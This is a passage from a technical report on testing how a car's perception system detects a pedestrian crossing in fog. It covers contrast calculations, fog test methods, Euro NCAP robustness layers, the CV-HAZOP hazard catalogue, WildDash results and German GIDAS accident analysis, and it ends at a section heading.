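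At 50 km/h, the car travels about 1.4 metres between updates of an object list that refreshes ten times a second, and it should stop before it touches the pedestrian. Adding 2 metres to allow for both gives the required range.

| | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 20 m | 40 m |
| Required detection range | 22 m | 42 m |
| Camera contrast remaining at that range | 27% | 8% |
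| Contrast of the dark coat at that range | 8% | 2.4% |
| Lidar signal remaining at that range | 7% | 0.6% |

At 30 km/h her coat still has more than 5 percent contrast at the required range. At 50 km/h it has less than half of that. A camera that needs 5 percent contrast would first detect her at 30 metres, and even if a car travelling at 50 km/h began braking one second later, it would hit her at about 20 km/h. With that camera alone, the car could drive no faster than about 39 km/h if it is to stop in time. The supplier can respond with a better detector or another sensor, and the manufacturer can make the car slow down in fog.

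When the car is 42 metres away, it is about 3 seconds from the crossing point. At 5 km/h the pedestrian covers 4.2 metres in that time, so on an ordinary lane she is still on the pavement. If the planner braked only once she was directly in the car's path, the car would be about 9 metres away and could not stop in time. The planner has to predict that she will step out, but it cannot brake for everybody on a pavement, so the object list must include her direction and speed.

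At 50 km/h, a workable pass criterion for the supplier would require the list to include her by the time the car is 42 metres from the crossing point, classed as a pedestrian, placed within 1 metre of her true position and moving towards the road. The list would have to keep her there until the car stops or she is clear. In the recording without her, it would have to contain no object in the car's path. The 1-metre tolerance and the class requirement are both choices.

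One successful run is weak evidence that the product detects the pedestrian reliably. Claiming with 95 percent confidence that it detects her at least 95 percent of the time would take 59 independent runs without a failure. Replaying the same recording 59 times doesn't count, because deterministic software will give the same result each time.

### Producing the fog

Recordings made in natural fog are the best material for a replay test because the fog affects every sensor as it would in use, including through headlight glare and water on the lens. But engineers cannot schedule natural fog, and its density can change between runs. They need an instrument to measure visibility throughout the test, and a dummy in place of the pedestrian.

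A fog chamber lets engineers control the density of the fog, but in one 30 metres long they cannot place a dummy 42 metres away. They can partly make up for this by putting the dummy closer in denser fog, because the loss of contrast depends on β multiplied by distance. A dummy at 25 metres in fog with 30 metres of visibility loses as much contrast as one at 42 metres with 50 metres of visibility. However, it looks 1.7 times as tall in the image, which makes the test too easy for a detector that struggles with small objects. The chamber is also too short for a car to approach at 50 km/h and brake.

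The best-known public collection, from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), has about 12,000 samples recorded on the road in various weathers and 1,500 recorded in a fog chamber. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which times its exposures to its own flashes of infrared light to exclude much of the light scattered by nearby fog. They considered extreme weather too rare in the data for training, so they trained their detector on clear-weather data and tested it on the bad weather. A supplier could divide its data the same way. But the published scores are for detectors and sensors from 2020, and do not show how a car sold in 2026 would perform.

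Adding fog to clear images is much cheaper. The software needs the distance to every point in the image, and it uses the contrast formula to fade each one towards the colour of the fog. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool did this to a large set of street scenes in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2018). Their densest standard setting has a β of 0.02, equivalent to 150 metres of visibility, so a pedestrian at 30 metres keeps about 55 percent of her contrast, compared with 17 percent in this entry. Passing on those images would therefore be weak evidence that a system could pass this entry. Denser fog is easy to generate, but the calculation fades the camera's electronic noise along with the scene. In real fog the signal shrinks and the noise stays, so the artificial image is easier than the real one unless engineers add the noise back.

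Full simulation can vary everything in the parameter table, including the car's braking, but it depends on sensor models. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe realistic ones as very complex to develop and demanding to run. Petersson and colleagues add that the models would have to reproduce combinations of sensors working together, which they regard as still under development. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests indispensable because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

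A test track has real sensors, a real car and a dummy that moves the same way each time, but normally no fog. Tests there can show whether the car stops once the pedestrian is in its list of detected objects.

A sensible order would be to use artificial fog to find roughly where the software stops detecting the woman, check a few densities around that point in a chamber, and base the final decision on recordings from natural fog. The engineers would then test the braking on the track. All of this assumes the sensor stays the same, since re-creating an old recording for a new sensor is a separate problem. Whatever the method, the engineers should also run the scene in clear air, because if the software misses the woman there too, the fog is not the cause. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* uses this comparison to decide whether a potential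 triggering condition is a real one for the system, and at what threshold it starts to matter.

### The crossing pedestrian in Euro NCAP's tests

The safety organisation Euro NCAP tests how well new cars brake for crossing pedestrians and publishes ratings for car buyers in Europe. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has three versions of the scene: an adult walking out from the near side at 5 km/h, an adult running from the far side at 8 km/h, and a child emerging from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. The car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night. The manufacturer predicts the result for every combination, and a laboratory checks a few chosen at random.

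The track must be dry and horizontal visibility must exceed 1 kilometre. At that visibility β is below 0.003, so at 42 metres the pedestrian keeps at least 88 percent of her contrast, compared with 8 percent in the fog entry. The perception task is therefore far easier than in the entry, even if the walking speed and the car's speed match it exactly.

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has also awarded points for robustness layers, its term for variations on the standard scenes. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems tuned to a narrow set of test conditions can score well and then perform worse after small, realistic changes. For frontal collisions, the layers account for about 10 percent of the score.

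One group of layers changes how the scene unfolds. The pedestrian may walk 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start 25 percent closer to the impact point, or cross at an angle. Another change is for a human driver to take over from the steering robot. Euro NCAP picks one of the claimed changes at random for each scenario, and the laboratory tests that change on the track.

The other group concerns perception and covers the pedestrian's appearance, darkness, low sun, headlight glare, clutter, obstructions and adverse weather. Euro NCAP defines the weather layer as the function remaining available in rain, fog, and dirt, ice or moisture, but has no track test for it. Euro NCAP can ask the laboratory for a check on darkness, headlight glare, clutter and obstructions. The protocol provides no such option for weather, where the manufacturer supplies evidence from its own driving.

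Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the exact track layouts. For pedestrians, it has 13 arrangements of clutter, including a dark parked SUV, a rubbish bin, a row of bollards and poles 7, 12 and 23 centimetres in diameter. The pole sizes match those that Petersson and colleagues found at crash sites, and their project contributed to the document. It also has layouts for obstructions and for the headlights of a stopped oncoming car, but no layout involves fog.

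A manufacturer can support a weather claim with little evidence. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) asks for at least three clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, that show the system classifying each claimed type of road user in the relevant conditions. Rain, fog and dirt share one layer, and none of the clips has to show fog. The template's driving-data table has rows for clear and cloudy skies and for dry, wet and snowy roads, but none for fog or visibility. Manufacturers may also leave out commercially sensitive figures. Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance if the function remains at least partly available and the manufacturer can justify the loss. Its stated aim is to judge whether the manufacturer made a reasonable effort at validation, not to compare detection rates.

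Such a claim adds very little to the score. All the layers for the adult walking from the near side are worth 0.125 points, out of 60 for frontal collisions, and the weather layer accounts for at most about 0.02 points of that. Improving fog performance just to raise the rating would therefore not be worth the money for a manufacturer.

The research behind the layers gives some idea of how fragile current systems can be. Palao and colleagues report tests on four vehicles with variations such as a dark dress, a high-visibility jacket, two pedestrians together, traffic cones and a cyclist partly hiding the pedestrian. Changes to the pedestrian's movement generally impaired performance more than changes to what was visible to the sensors. But a few roadside cones or a partly hidden pedestrian greatly reduced the braking response of some vehicles that scored well in the standard scene. The tests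 did not include fog, but if cones can weaken a system's response in clear air, a supplier has no reason to assume that a good score there will carry over to 50 metres of visibility.

Euro NCAP has gone no further in large part because every laboratory must be able to produce the same conditions for every car. Palao and colleagues mention weather effects as a possible addition from 2029 onwards, probably with more simulation and real-world testing.

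## The CV-HAZOP catalogue of computer vision hazards

In 2015, researchers at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology published CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of conditions that make images hard for software to interpret. It is the nearest public equivalent of a supplier's known-case database, although its entries describe ways experts thought a product could fail rather than actual failures of a particular product.

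The reason for keeping such a list is the same, though. AIT (2014) argued on a project poster that problems that affected earlier systems are likely to challenge new ones in similar conditions, so drawing on past experience makes testing more efficient.

### From chemical plants to cameras

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team searches a design for things that could go wrong. The British company ICI developed the method for chemical plants in the early 1970s, and engineers later adopted it for nuclear power, oil, food, water and railways. The team takes one item at a time, lists the parameters that describe it, and combines each parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve (the item), flow (the parameter) and "too much" (the guide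 word). The team then asks what too much flow through that valve would mean, what harm could follow and what would prevent it.

Many combinations turn out to be harmless or meaningless. The method is useful because somebody has to consider each one, including those nobody had thought of at the start.

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues chose HAZOP over two other standard methods: failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to its causes. They preferred HAZOP because it suits systems that engineers know little about at the outset and is the only one of the three with guide words to prompt ideas.

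### Seven locations and 884 combinations

The AIT team needed a counterpart to the drawing of a chemical plant, so it modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches a camera. The camera turns the light into data, and an algorithm interprets the data. Anything that causes information to be lost or distorted counts as a hazard, and the team classified each hazard by where the loss first occurs.

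This gave seven locations: light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They have 52 parameters in total. The medium's five parameters are transparency, spectrum (its colour), texture (uneven density, or waves on water), wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.

The team used the seven guide words found in every HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". It added five for space, such as "close/remote", and five for time, such as "faster/slower". Applying the 17 guide words to 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. For each combination, the contributors wrote down what the deviation could mean and its possible consequences. The entries below are from a 2017 journal version of the paper, reprinted in Zendel (2023), *Test Data for Dependable Computer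 Vision Applications*.

| Entry | Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Light source, intensity | More | Light is stronger than expected | Too much light in the scene | Lit objects are overexposed |
| 271 | Medium, particles | Faster | Particles move faster than expected | Particles leave blurred streaks | Streaks obscure the scene and recognition suffers badly |
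| 584 | Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Objects stand at regular intervals | Similar objects form a regular pattern | Software confuses one object with another |
| 1154 | Observer, resolution | More | Sensor resolution is higher than expected | More noise than expected | Software makes more errors |

Entry 125 applies easily to driving. If a pedestrian stands in the beam of strong headlights, her coat may appear in the image as a white patch without edges. The entry gives no minimum light intensity, so it is only a functional scenario.

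Entry 271 concerns the medium, but it describes driving snow or spray better than fog, because a camera cannot pick out single fog droplets. Fog fits better under transparency, which the team defined as the dimming of light per unit of distance, essentially β in the contrast formula used for the pedestrian in fog. Applied to transparency, the method gives an entry like this one, which is not from the catalogue: "less" transparency means the air dims light more than expected, so distant objects lose contrast and the software misses a woman in a dark coat 42 metres away.

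An engineer could have written that entry without any guide words. The guide word "spatial aperiodic" is more useful, because it suggests that transparency might vary irregularly along the street. A car could then drive from clear air into dense fog without time to slow down, which a test in uniform fog would never show. Entry 1154 is similarly unexpected, since few people would list a better sensor as a hazard. It is also relevant to a supplier replacing an old camera with a sharper one.

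### Who compiled the list

The method inevitably produces duplicates because the same hazard can be entered in more than one way. Fog, for example, can be entered as less transparency or as more particles. At least three of the four authors analysed each location. All contributors worked through the combinations separately, then compared, discussed and merged their results into one list. Zendel's later account adds that they used the discussions to remove duplicates.

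The work took a year and produced 947 unique, meaningful entries. There are more entries than combinations because one combination can have several meanings. Some combinations have none; "close" and "remote", for instance, make no sense for a camera's electronics.

Sources differ slightly on the number of experts. The 2015 paper credits its four authors and six other contributors, from Siemens, a research institute in Heidelberg, Fraunhofer and AIT, while a short project summary by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger gives the number as nine. None of the affiliations listed in the paper is a car manufacturer or automotive supplier.

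The team still reported 947 meaningful entries in 2017, while Zendel put the published list at 1,470 entries in 2023. Part of the increase may come from a different way of counting, since the numbers assigned to entries already went up to at least 1,350 in 2017.

### Measuring test data against the catalogue

A tester can use the catalogue to find what a set of test images lacks. Zendel and colleagues tried this with stereo vision, which estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras. They specified indoor rooms and outdoor roads, and included snow, fog and rain.

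Six experts first narrowed the general list of 947 entries for this task. They removed 552 as inapplicable and another 106 as impossible to judge from the images alone, which left 289. They then searched three widely used datasets for at least one example of each remaining hazard.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
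| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Most of the hazards identified in the three datasets involved too much light, too little light, surfaces without texture, or one object hiding another. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, of the sensor, and of several light sources acting together. A stereo system could therefore score well on all of them without being tested in dense fog. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel and colleagues extended the survey to five datasets, including synthetic ones, and listed test cases that were still missing.

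The team also tested whether the hazards made the task harder. It outlined the hazards in the images, ran six stereo algorithms, and counted the pixels where the measured shift between left and right images was wrong by more than 2 pixels. In the 2017 version, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.07 to 2.31 times the rate for whole images, depending on the algorithm and dataset. Boxes of the same size at random positions showed no significant increase. For one of the six algorithms, the difference between outlined areas and whole images was not statistically significant.

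This is good evidence that the experts picked out difficult areas, but all six algorithms were hand-designed, without neural networks. The KITTI results are also uncertain because the reference distances come from a laser scanner, which measures reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials poorly. These distances cover 46 percent of the pixels in whole images but only 37 percent inside the outlines. The hazards had degraded the reference data as well as the images, just as fog can hide a pedestrian from an annotator.

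The coverage figure ignores how strongly a hazard appears. One example is enough to count a hazard as covered, so a single image of thin mist would count the same as a hundred recordings at different densities. Zendel and colleagues say that a test set should ideally contain each hazard at increasing strength, so that testers can find the point where the algorithm fails. The figure also ignores combinations of hazards. With 289 hazards, there are 41,616 possible pairs and almost 4 million sets of three. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes including every CV-HAZOP risk as a measure of test coverage, but warns that systematic sampling leads to this combinatorial explosion. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), from Bosch, also treats the catalogue as a basis for judging how thorough test data are.

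### From the catalogue to WildDash

WildDash is a public benchmark based on the catalogue. It tests software that assigns every pixel of a road scene to a class such as road, car or person. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (*WildDash*, 2018) removed the catalogue entries that did not fit this task and rewrote the rest for road scenes. The removed entries included most effects that develop over time, because the software receives only one image.

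Ideally they would have measured the effect of every hazard separately, but they could not find enough images of each. The cause is also not always clear from the image, since blur may come from motion or poor focus. They therefore merged the hazards into ten groups: blur, covered roads, lens distortion, a visible car bonnet, hidden objects, overexposure, underexposure, particles in the air (including fog, rain and snow), unusual-looking objects, and dirt or reflections on the windscreen.

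The images came from dashcam videos on YouTube. The team selected about 1,800 frames and rated each hazard group in each frame as absent, low or high. The first release contained 70 public test images and 141 hidden ones. It also had 15 "negative" images, such as an aquarium or a road scene turned upside down, for which good software should report that it cannot produce a reliable result. A supplier's database could include such cases too, because a car may be able to slow down if its camera system reports this kind of failure.

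To measure the effect of a hazard, the benchmark compares average scores between groups of images:

loss = 1 − min(score_low, score_high) / max(score_none, score_low)

If software scores 40 percent on images without particles, 35 percent with a few and 30 percent with many, the loss is 1 − 30/40, or 25 percent. The low group, images with a few particles, appears in both halves of the formula because a few particles may or may not affect the software.

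However, the foggy and clear images show different scenes. If the foggy frames also tend to be darker or contain more distant vehicles, part of the loss is not due to fog. Testing on the same scene in clear air, as for the fog entry, would avoid this problem, but nobody can do that with other people's dashcam videos.

### What the WildDash results show

In 2018, the team trained one neural network on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets. It scored 64 percent on new images from the same dataset, where 100 percent means perfect agreement with the reference labels, and 15 percent on the hidden WildDash images. The best network in the paper, which the team trained on a larger and more international dataset called Mapillary Vistas, reached 30 percent on WildDash. Overexposure was the most damaging hazard for that network, with a loss of 47 percent, followed by underexposure with 34 percent.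 Results for particles varied widely. The team attributed this to grouping fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and planned to split the group.

Those scores are out of date. Wizwand's *Semantic Segmentation on WildDash 1*, a third-party list of results, includes a score of 69.7 percent from February 2022.

By then the team had built WildDash 2, a much larger successor with 5,032 scenes. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022) used it in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* for a harder task, in which the software also has to separate individual cars and people. They trained a network only on Mapillary Vistas and tested it, then trained it further on a mixture that included WildDash 2 images and tested it again on hidden ones.

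| Hazard group | Loss before training on WildDash 2 | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Covered road | 47% | 21% |
| Particles (fog, rain, snow) | 30% | 15% (not significant) |
| Windscreen | 29% | 26% |
| Underexposure | 28% | 11% |
| Blur | 23% | 16% (not significant) |
| Overexposure | 16% | 7% (not significant) |

Training on difficult scenes seems to have helped with most hazards but hardly with windscreens. The particle figures rest on very few images, since only 1.9 percent of the dataset, or about 96 frames, shows heavy particles. If the hidden test set has the same proportion, it contains about a dozen. Rain is hard to collect because the drops are often invisible in a still image or land on the windscreen, where they count towards a different group. Fog, rain and snow still shared a group in this version.

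The most recent results on the WildDash benchmark's own site are in an undated leaderboard of only three algorithms, the best with an overall score of 27.8 percent. Their losses from particles range from 22 to 42 percent. These scores are not comparable with the 69.7 percent on the first version because the task is harder and the images are different. Results from three research algorithms are also weak evidence of how well the products suppliers sell in 2026 perform.

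The leaderboard shows why a supplier shouldn't use relative loss as a pass criterion. The algorithm with the lowest overall score has the smallest losses from blur, covered roads and overexposure. Software that already performs poorly in clear conditions has less performance to lose in bad ones. The score is also an average over 26 classes, so a 30 percent loss does not mean that the software misses 30 percent more pedestrians.

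A supplier could copy two of WildDash's practices. First, developers may make only three submissions and are told not to use them to adjust their software, which limits the unintentional tuning that weakens any reusable test set. Second, the 2022 team trained classifiers to search for difficult frames automatically. In a trial on 1,061 frames, 23 of which were severe, the particle classifier marked 65 as severe, but only 11 of those were. It marked another 11 severe frames as mild and missed one. A person checking the frames it finds would have far fewer to look at.

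### Failures that experts would not name

Guide words make the search systematic, but people still have to supply the parameters and recognise the dangers. A guide phrase such as "more than expected" also depends on what the experts expected. The catalogue therefore records what experts in optics and image processing consider difficult. It defines a hazard as a loss of information, which suits fog and glare well but suits neural networks less well, because a network can fail on an image in which all the information is present. In Koopman's example, a light haze that looks unremarkable to a human causes perception to fail.

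The first WildDash experiments give some evidence of how much the catalogue leaves out. With a similar number of training images, a network trained on Mapillary Vistas scored 27 percent on the hidden images, while the Cityscapes network scored 15 percent. The choice of training data affected the score as much as many of the hazards did, and inspecting test images for glare or blur could not have revealed this effect. The evidence is only partial because Mapillary Vistas may also contain more of the listed hazards.

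The catalogue does have a location for the algorithm, and entry 1350 covers errors that arise because the software's models are incomplete. But every perception system has incomplete models, so the entry does not help a tester choose which scenes to record. The catalogue may also list hazards that do not affect performance. In the 2022 results, three of the ten groups (lens distortion, visible bonnets and unusual-looking objects) had no statistically significant effect before the extra training, although WildDash 2 has very few images with strong distortion or unusual objects.

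CV-HAZOP is also limited to cameras and other sensors that form images from light. A radar supplier would need a new model, with its own locations and parameters for echoes and interference.

### Generating combinations from an ontology

A HAZOP mostly examines one deviation at a time. Some entries involve interactions, such as two lights shining on one object, but nobody goes through all 41,616 pairs. An ontology can cover these combinations. It is a formal vocabulary that specifies the kinds of things a scene can contain, how they can relate and which combinations are impossible. A computer can then generate every scene the rules allow.

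Suppose an ontology for the crossing pedestrian has four kinds of weather (clear, rain, snow and dense fog), three kinds of light (ordinary daylight, glaring low sun and night), three kinds of clothing, two crossing positions and two directions. These combine to give 144 scenes. A rule that glaring sun cannot occur in dense fog removes 12, leaving 132.

The argument for using an ontology is that experts are good at naming difficult conditions but are likely to leave out combinations, especially of conditions that seem harmless separately. The AIT experts had guide words to help them, which only partly answers this criticism. If moderate fog, dark clothing and an unexpected crossing place cause trouble only together, three separate catalogue entries won't produce a scene that combines them, whereas an ontology with those three terms will.

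However, an ontology can't produce anything outside its vocabulary. If the vocabulary omits electric scooters or patchy fog, none of the thousands of generated scenes will include them. So the two methods work best in sequence, with a HAZOP to find the terms and an ontology to combine them.

The number of scenes then becomes the problem. Testers can reduce it by requiring only that every pair of values appears in at least one scene, which takes roughly a dozen scenes in this example instead of 132. But those scenes may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Testers could instead keep the combinations that matter most on the road, but neither a catalogue nor an ontology contains any measure of exposure. They would need outside evidence for that, such as accident records that include the weather, the light and what the driver could see.

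## Checking expert lists against German accident records

Experts are probably right to list "pedestrian hidden by a parked van" as a danger, but the list itself contains no evidence for it. In VVM, a German research project on verifying and validating automated vehicles for cities, engineers from the suppliers Bosch and ZF and researchers from the German Aerospace Center searched accident records for that evidence. Bosch and BMW coordinated the project. The team studied urban traffic in general rather than failures of the companies' own products.

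### From a suspected danger to a tested one

VVM calls a suspected danger a criticality phenomenon. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a concrete factor in a scenario, or a combination of factors, associated with increased criticality. Criticality is the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues, and it rises as they run out of ways to avoid harm. A parked van that hides a pedestrian qualifies because it leaves the driver less distance to brake once the pedestrian appears. Unlike a triggering condition, a criticality phenomenon need not expose a weakness in any particular product.

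"Associated" is a weaker claim than "causes". Open umbrellas are associated with skidding cars because rain brings out both. The method therefore looks for an association first and a cause later:

1. Experts or data suggest a factor, such as occlusion (something blocking the view). Engineers decide how general it should be, since occlusion covers both hidden pedestrians and hidden vehicles.
2. They define the factor in a formal vocabulary, so that a computer can recognise it in data.
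3. They check whether the factor goes together with danger. If the association is too weak, they broaden the factor, narrow it or drop it.
4. Unless an earlier explanation already covers the factor, they draw a causal path from its origins to the danger.
5. They test that path against data and revise it if it explains too little.

The formal vocabulary is an ontology, used here to recognise factors in recordings instead of generating combinations of them. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) applies the ontology to drone recordings of German intersections. For example, the ontology defines a bicyclist as a human who rides a bicycle, and software can then find bicyclists who wrongly use a pedestrian crossing.

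For the causal step, Tjark Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) draw the assumed causes as a graph of variables joined by arrows in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*. For the hidden pedestrian, the arrows might run from the parked van to a blocked line of sight, then to late detection and less distance left to brake. The graph should also include anything that affects both occlusion and danger. For example, narrow streets may have more parked vans and slower traffic, so a simple comparison of streets with and without vans could make occlusion look less dangerous than it is.

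This step takes a lot of data. For slippery roads, the researchers' main example, one way to isolate the effect requires nine more measurements, including tyre temperature and the car's planned steering. By 2023, the project had modelled causes for only a few factors.

The approach assumes that the number of relevant factors is manageable and that these factors leave traces in a growing body of data. Neurohr and colleagues consider their evidence for both assumptions inconclusive. The second is more doubtful for a perception system, because a scene that is difficult only for a camera may leave no trace in records of human driving.

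### The figures from GIDAS

The project's largest source of evidence was GIDAS, the German In-Depth Accident Study, whose investigators document and reconstruct accidents that injure people. Accident researchers regard it as representative of German accidents. Neurohr (2021) presented an analysis of 12,394 urban accidents involving a passenger car in *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation*. The team had searched these accidents for 116 of the 166 factors on its list and found occlusion in 2,701, or about 22 percent. Kalisvaart and colleagues report that Neurohr said in his workshop talk that most accidents had four or more factors and about 55 percent had four to seven.

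*Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* (Babisch, Neurohr and colleagues, 2023) contains the full analysis. Its distribution of factors per accident, which Neurohr and colleagues reproduce, confirms what he said in 2021. The counts add up to 12,997 accidents, of which 82 percent have at least four factors and 55 percent have four to seven. The median is six.

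Neurohr and colleagues give the number of accidents as 15,417 in their text, but their percentages are correct only for a total of 12,997. For example, they report occlusion in 2,978 accidents, or 22.9 percent. A project poster, *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database* (Schoenawa and Neurohr), also gives 12,997, so that is the safer figure.

The team recorded only whether each factor was present in an accident, not how much it contributed, so an accident with six factors does not necessarily have six causes. The poster describes a fatal accident with 16 factors, in which a pedestrian in dark clothing walked into the road against a red light on a rainy night. The factors include rain and reduced friction, which are closely related, and "running a red light" and "violating right of way", which describe the same act. The researchers excluded common overlaps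 between general and specific factors when they counted factors per accident, but the totals still depend on how finely experts divide their list.

A factor missing from the accident records may still be dangerous. The team could not search for 50 of its 166 factors in GIDAS, so the records are no reason to drop them. Rahmani and colleagues likewise value expert methods partly because these methods can identify cases that may never appear in crash databases.

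### A query for a pedestrian who is hard to see

Babisch and colleagues translated each factor from ordinary language into a database query. At that point the factors had no formal definitions, so the team skipped that step and wrote the queries directly for GIDAS. The following query is an illustration with invented field names. It searches for pedestrians whom a driver could not see or could see only poorly:

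```
SELECT case_number, weight, injury_severity
FROM accidents
WHERE area = 'urban'
  AND passenger_car = 'yes'
  AND other_party = 'pedestrian'
  AND (driver_view_blocked = 'yes'
       OR (light = 'night' AND clothing = 'dark')
       OR visibility_m < 200);
```

The first three conditions limit the search to the relevant accidents. The part in brackets splits "hidden or poorly visible" into three alternatives: something blocked the view, she wore dark clothes at night, or there was heavy fog. The weight corrects for any types of accident that appear too often or too rarely in the sample.

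Suppose the woman in the fog entry had been hit. No van hid her and it was not night, so the query could find her accident only through its last alternative, which uses the estimated visibility in metres. If the investigator had written "fog" without giving that estimate, the query would miss her accident and count it as one without poor visibility. A better query would also search the weather field for "fog" and list accidents with missing values separately.

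The query also combines darkness, fog and parked vans, which a supplier would want to keep separate because radar can help with the first two but often not with the third. Babisch and colleagues kept factors separate by giving each its own column in a table, with a 1 for accidents in which it was present and a 0 for the rest. But a 1 for "occlusion" and a 1 for "pedestrian on road" do not show that the pedestrian was hidden, because the van may have blocked the view of a cyclist instead. To find hidden pedestrians, the query has to link the obstruction to the person, which is one reason Neurohr and colleagues recommend defining factors formally before searching any database.

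### Exposure and severity

To decide which factors matter most, Babisch and colleagues estimated the risk that human drivers face from each one. They multiplied exposure, controllability and severity, the same three criteria that BMW uses to select its cases:

risk = P(factor) × P(accident | factor) × P(severity | accident, factor)

GIDAS cannot supply the first two terms, because it contains no journeys that ended safely. It does not show how often drivers pass a parked van without incident. The researchers got around this with Bayes' theorem, which allows them to replace the product of those two terms:

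P(factor) × P(accident | factor) = P(factor | accident) × P(accident)

Both terms on the right can be estimated. Occlusion is present in 22.9 percent of the accidents, and the published results imply about 825 accidents with injuries per billion kilometres of urban driving. Multiplying the two gives about 189 accidents with occlusion per billion kilometres. Of these, 17.2 percent, or about 33 per billion kilometres, cause serious or fatal injuries.

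| Factor | Accidents | Share of all accidents | Share with serious or fatal injury | Serious or fatal accidents per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 7,156 | 55.1% | 15.4% | 70.3 |
| Other road user violates right of way | 2,644 | 20.3% | 17.9% | 30.2 |
| Occlusion | 2,978 | 22.9% | 17.2% | 32.6 |
| All three together | 1,082 | 8.3% | 21.4% | 14.7 |

The last row is the most useful for choosing difficult scenes. If the three factors were independent, they would coincide in about 330 accidents. They coincide in more than three times as many, and those accidents are more severe than accidents with any one of the factors taken alone. The combination is not rare, though, and people at the 2021 workshop disagreed about whether such combinations are edge cases. A supplier can use the figures to set priorities without settling that question.

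However, the calculation does not separate exposure from controllability. The presence of occlusion in 23 percent of accidents suggests that it makes them much more likely if drivers' views are blocked on only 5 percent of urban kilometres, but it may make no difference if they are blocked on 23 percent. Without a comparison with ordinary traffic, the 2021 figure shows only that occlusion is common in accidents, although Neurohr called it a strong indication that occlusion is relevant.

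The ranking by risk has the same weakness. Strong braking comes first, with 476 accidents per billion kilometres, although drivers usually brake hard because they are already in danger. Intersections are second, occlusion is eighth, and dark clothing on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users is 14th. Fog is not in the top twenty, which may only mean that fog is rare. Its absence is weak evidence about the risk per kilometre driven in fog, which is what matters for a product sold for use in fog.

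### Accidents by human drivers

These accidents happened mostly to human drivers, so BMW treats accident databases only as inspiration. The VVM researchers accept much of this objection. They separated factors that matter in human traffic from those that matter only to vehicles with sensors, and all 166 factors for GIDAS came from the first group. They also note that the records leave out near misses and depend partly on what shaken people remember.

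Their own classification, which distinguishes perfect technology from real technology, helps to show which results carry over. A perfect camera has unlimited resolution and makes no errors within its field of view, but it cannot see through a van. A real camera can also be blinded by the sun, and its software may mistake one object for another because of gaps in the training data. In March 2022, the project's database contained 299 factors, of which 32 were relevant even to a perfect camera and 35 to a real one.

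A factor that would stop even a perfect camera from seeing something usually stops the human eye too, so accident records are good evidence for it. Records of human drivers' accidents cannot reveal errors in real technology, such as a certain network confusing a pedestrian with a post. Neurohr and colleagues note that engineers can describe these errors only for a specific product, by generalising from what they observe. Fog is an intermediate case because it impairs both drivers and cameras, but not necessarily to the same degree.

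The best reply to the objection is that the severity and context of human accidents are still relevant to automated cars, even when the cause is different. A pedestrian hit at 40 km/h suffers much the same injuries whoever is driving, and pedestrians step out from behind the same parked vans. But human drivers often brake before impact, which lowers the impact speed. A car whose camera misses the pedestrian completely may not brake at all, so the injuries may be more severe than those recorded in GIDAS.

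The *GIDAS Pre-Crash Matrix (PCM)*, a data format developed at VUFO, an accident research institute in Dresden, describes the people and vehicles, their movements and their surroundings before the first collision. Petzold, Unger and Liers, researchers at the institute, have turned urban car accidents from GIDAS into catalogues of scenarios with adjustable parameters. A supplier could take the positions and speeds for a test from such a catalogue, but would still need to stage or simulate the scene to obtain sensor signals.

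VVM engineers studied fog by simulating 100,000 versions of a scene in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car travelling at up to 30 km/h. They varied the visibility, the road friction and the position of parked vehicles. No version was highly critical when all three were favourable. Poor visibility alone produced some highly critical versions, spread across many combinations of speed and position. Parked vehicles close to the crossing produced them mainly when the car and pedestrian were both moving fast.

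This supports treating fog as a danger in its own right, but the simulation modeled fog mainly as a limit on the camera's range. It did not test whether recognition software can detect a person in a dark coat against a grey street. The criticality measures also conflicted over large parts of the results, and one score was close to the maximum for a run in which the car stopped safely just before the crossing.

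### What data from automated vehicles would add

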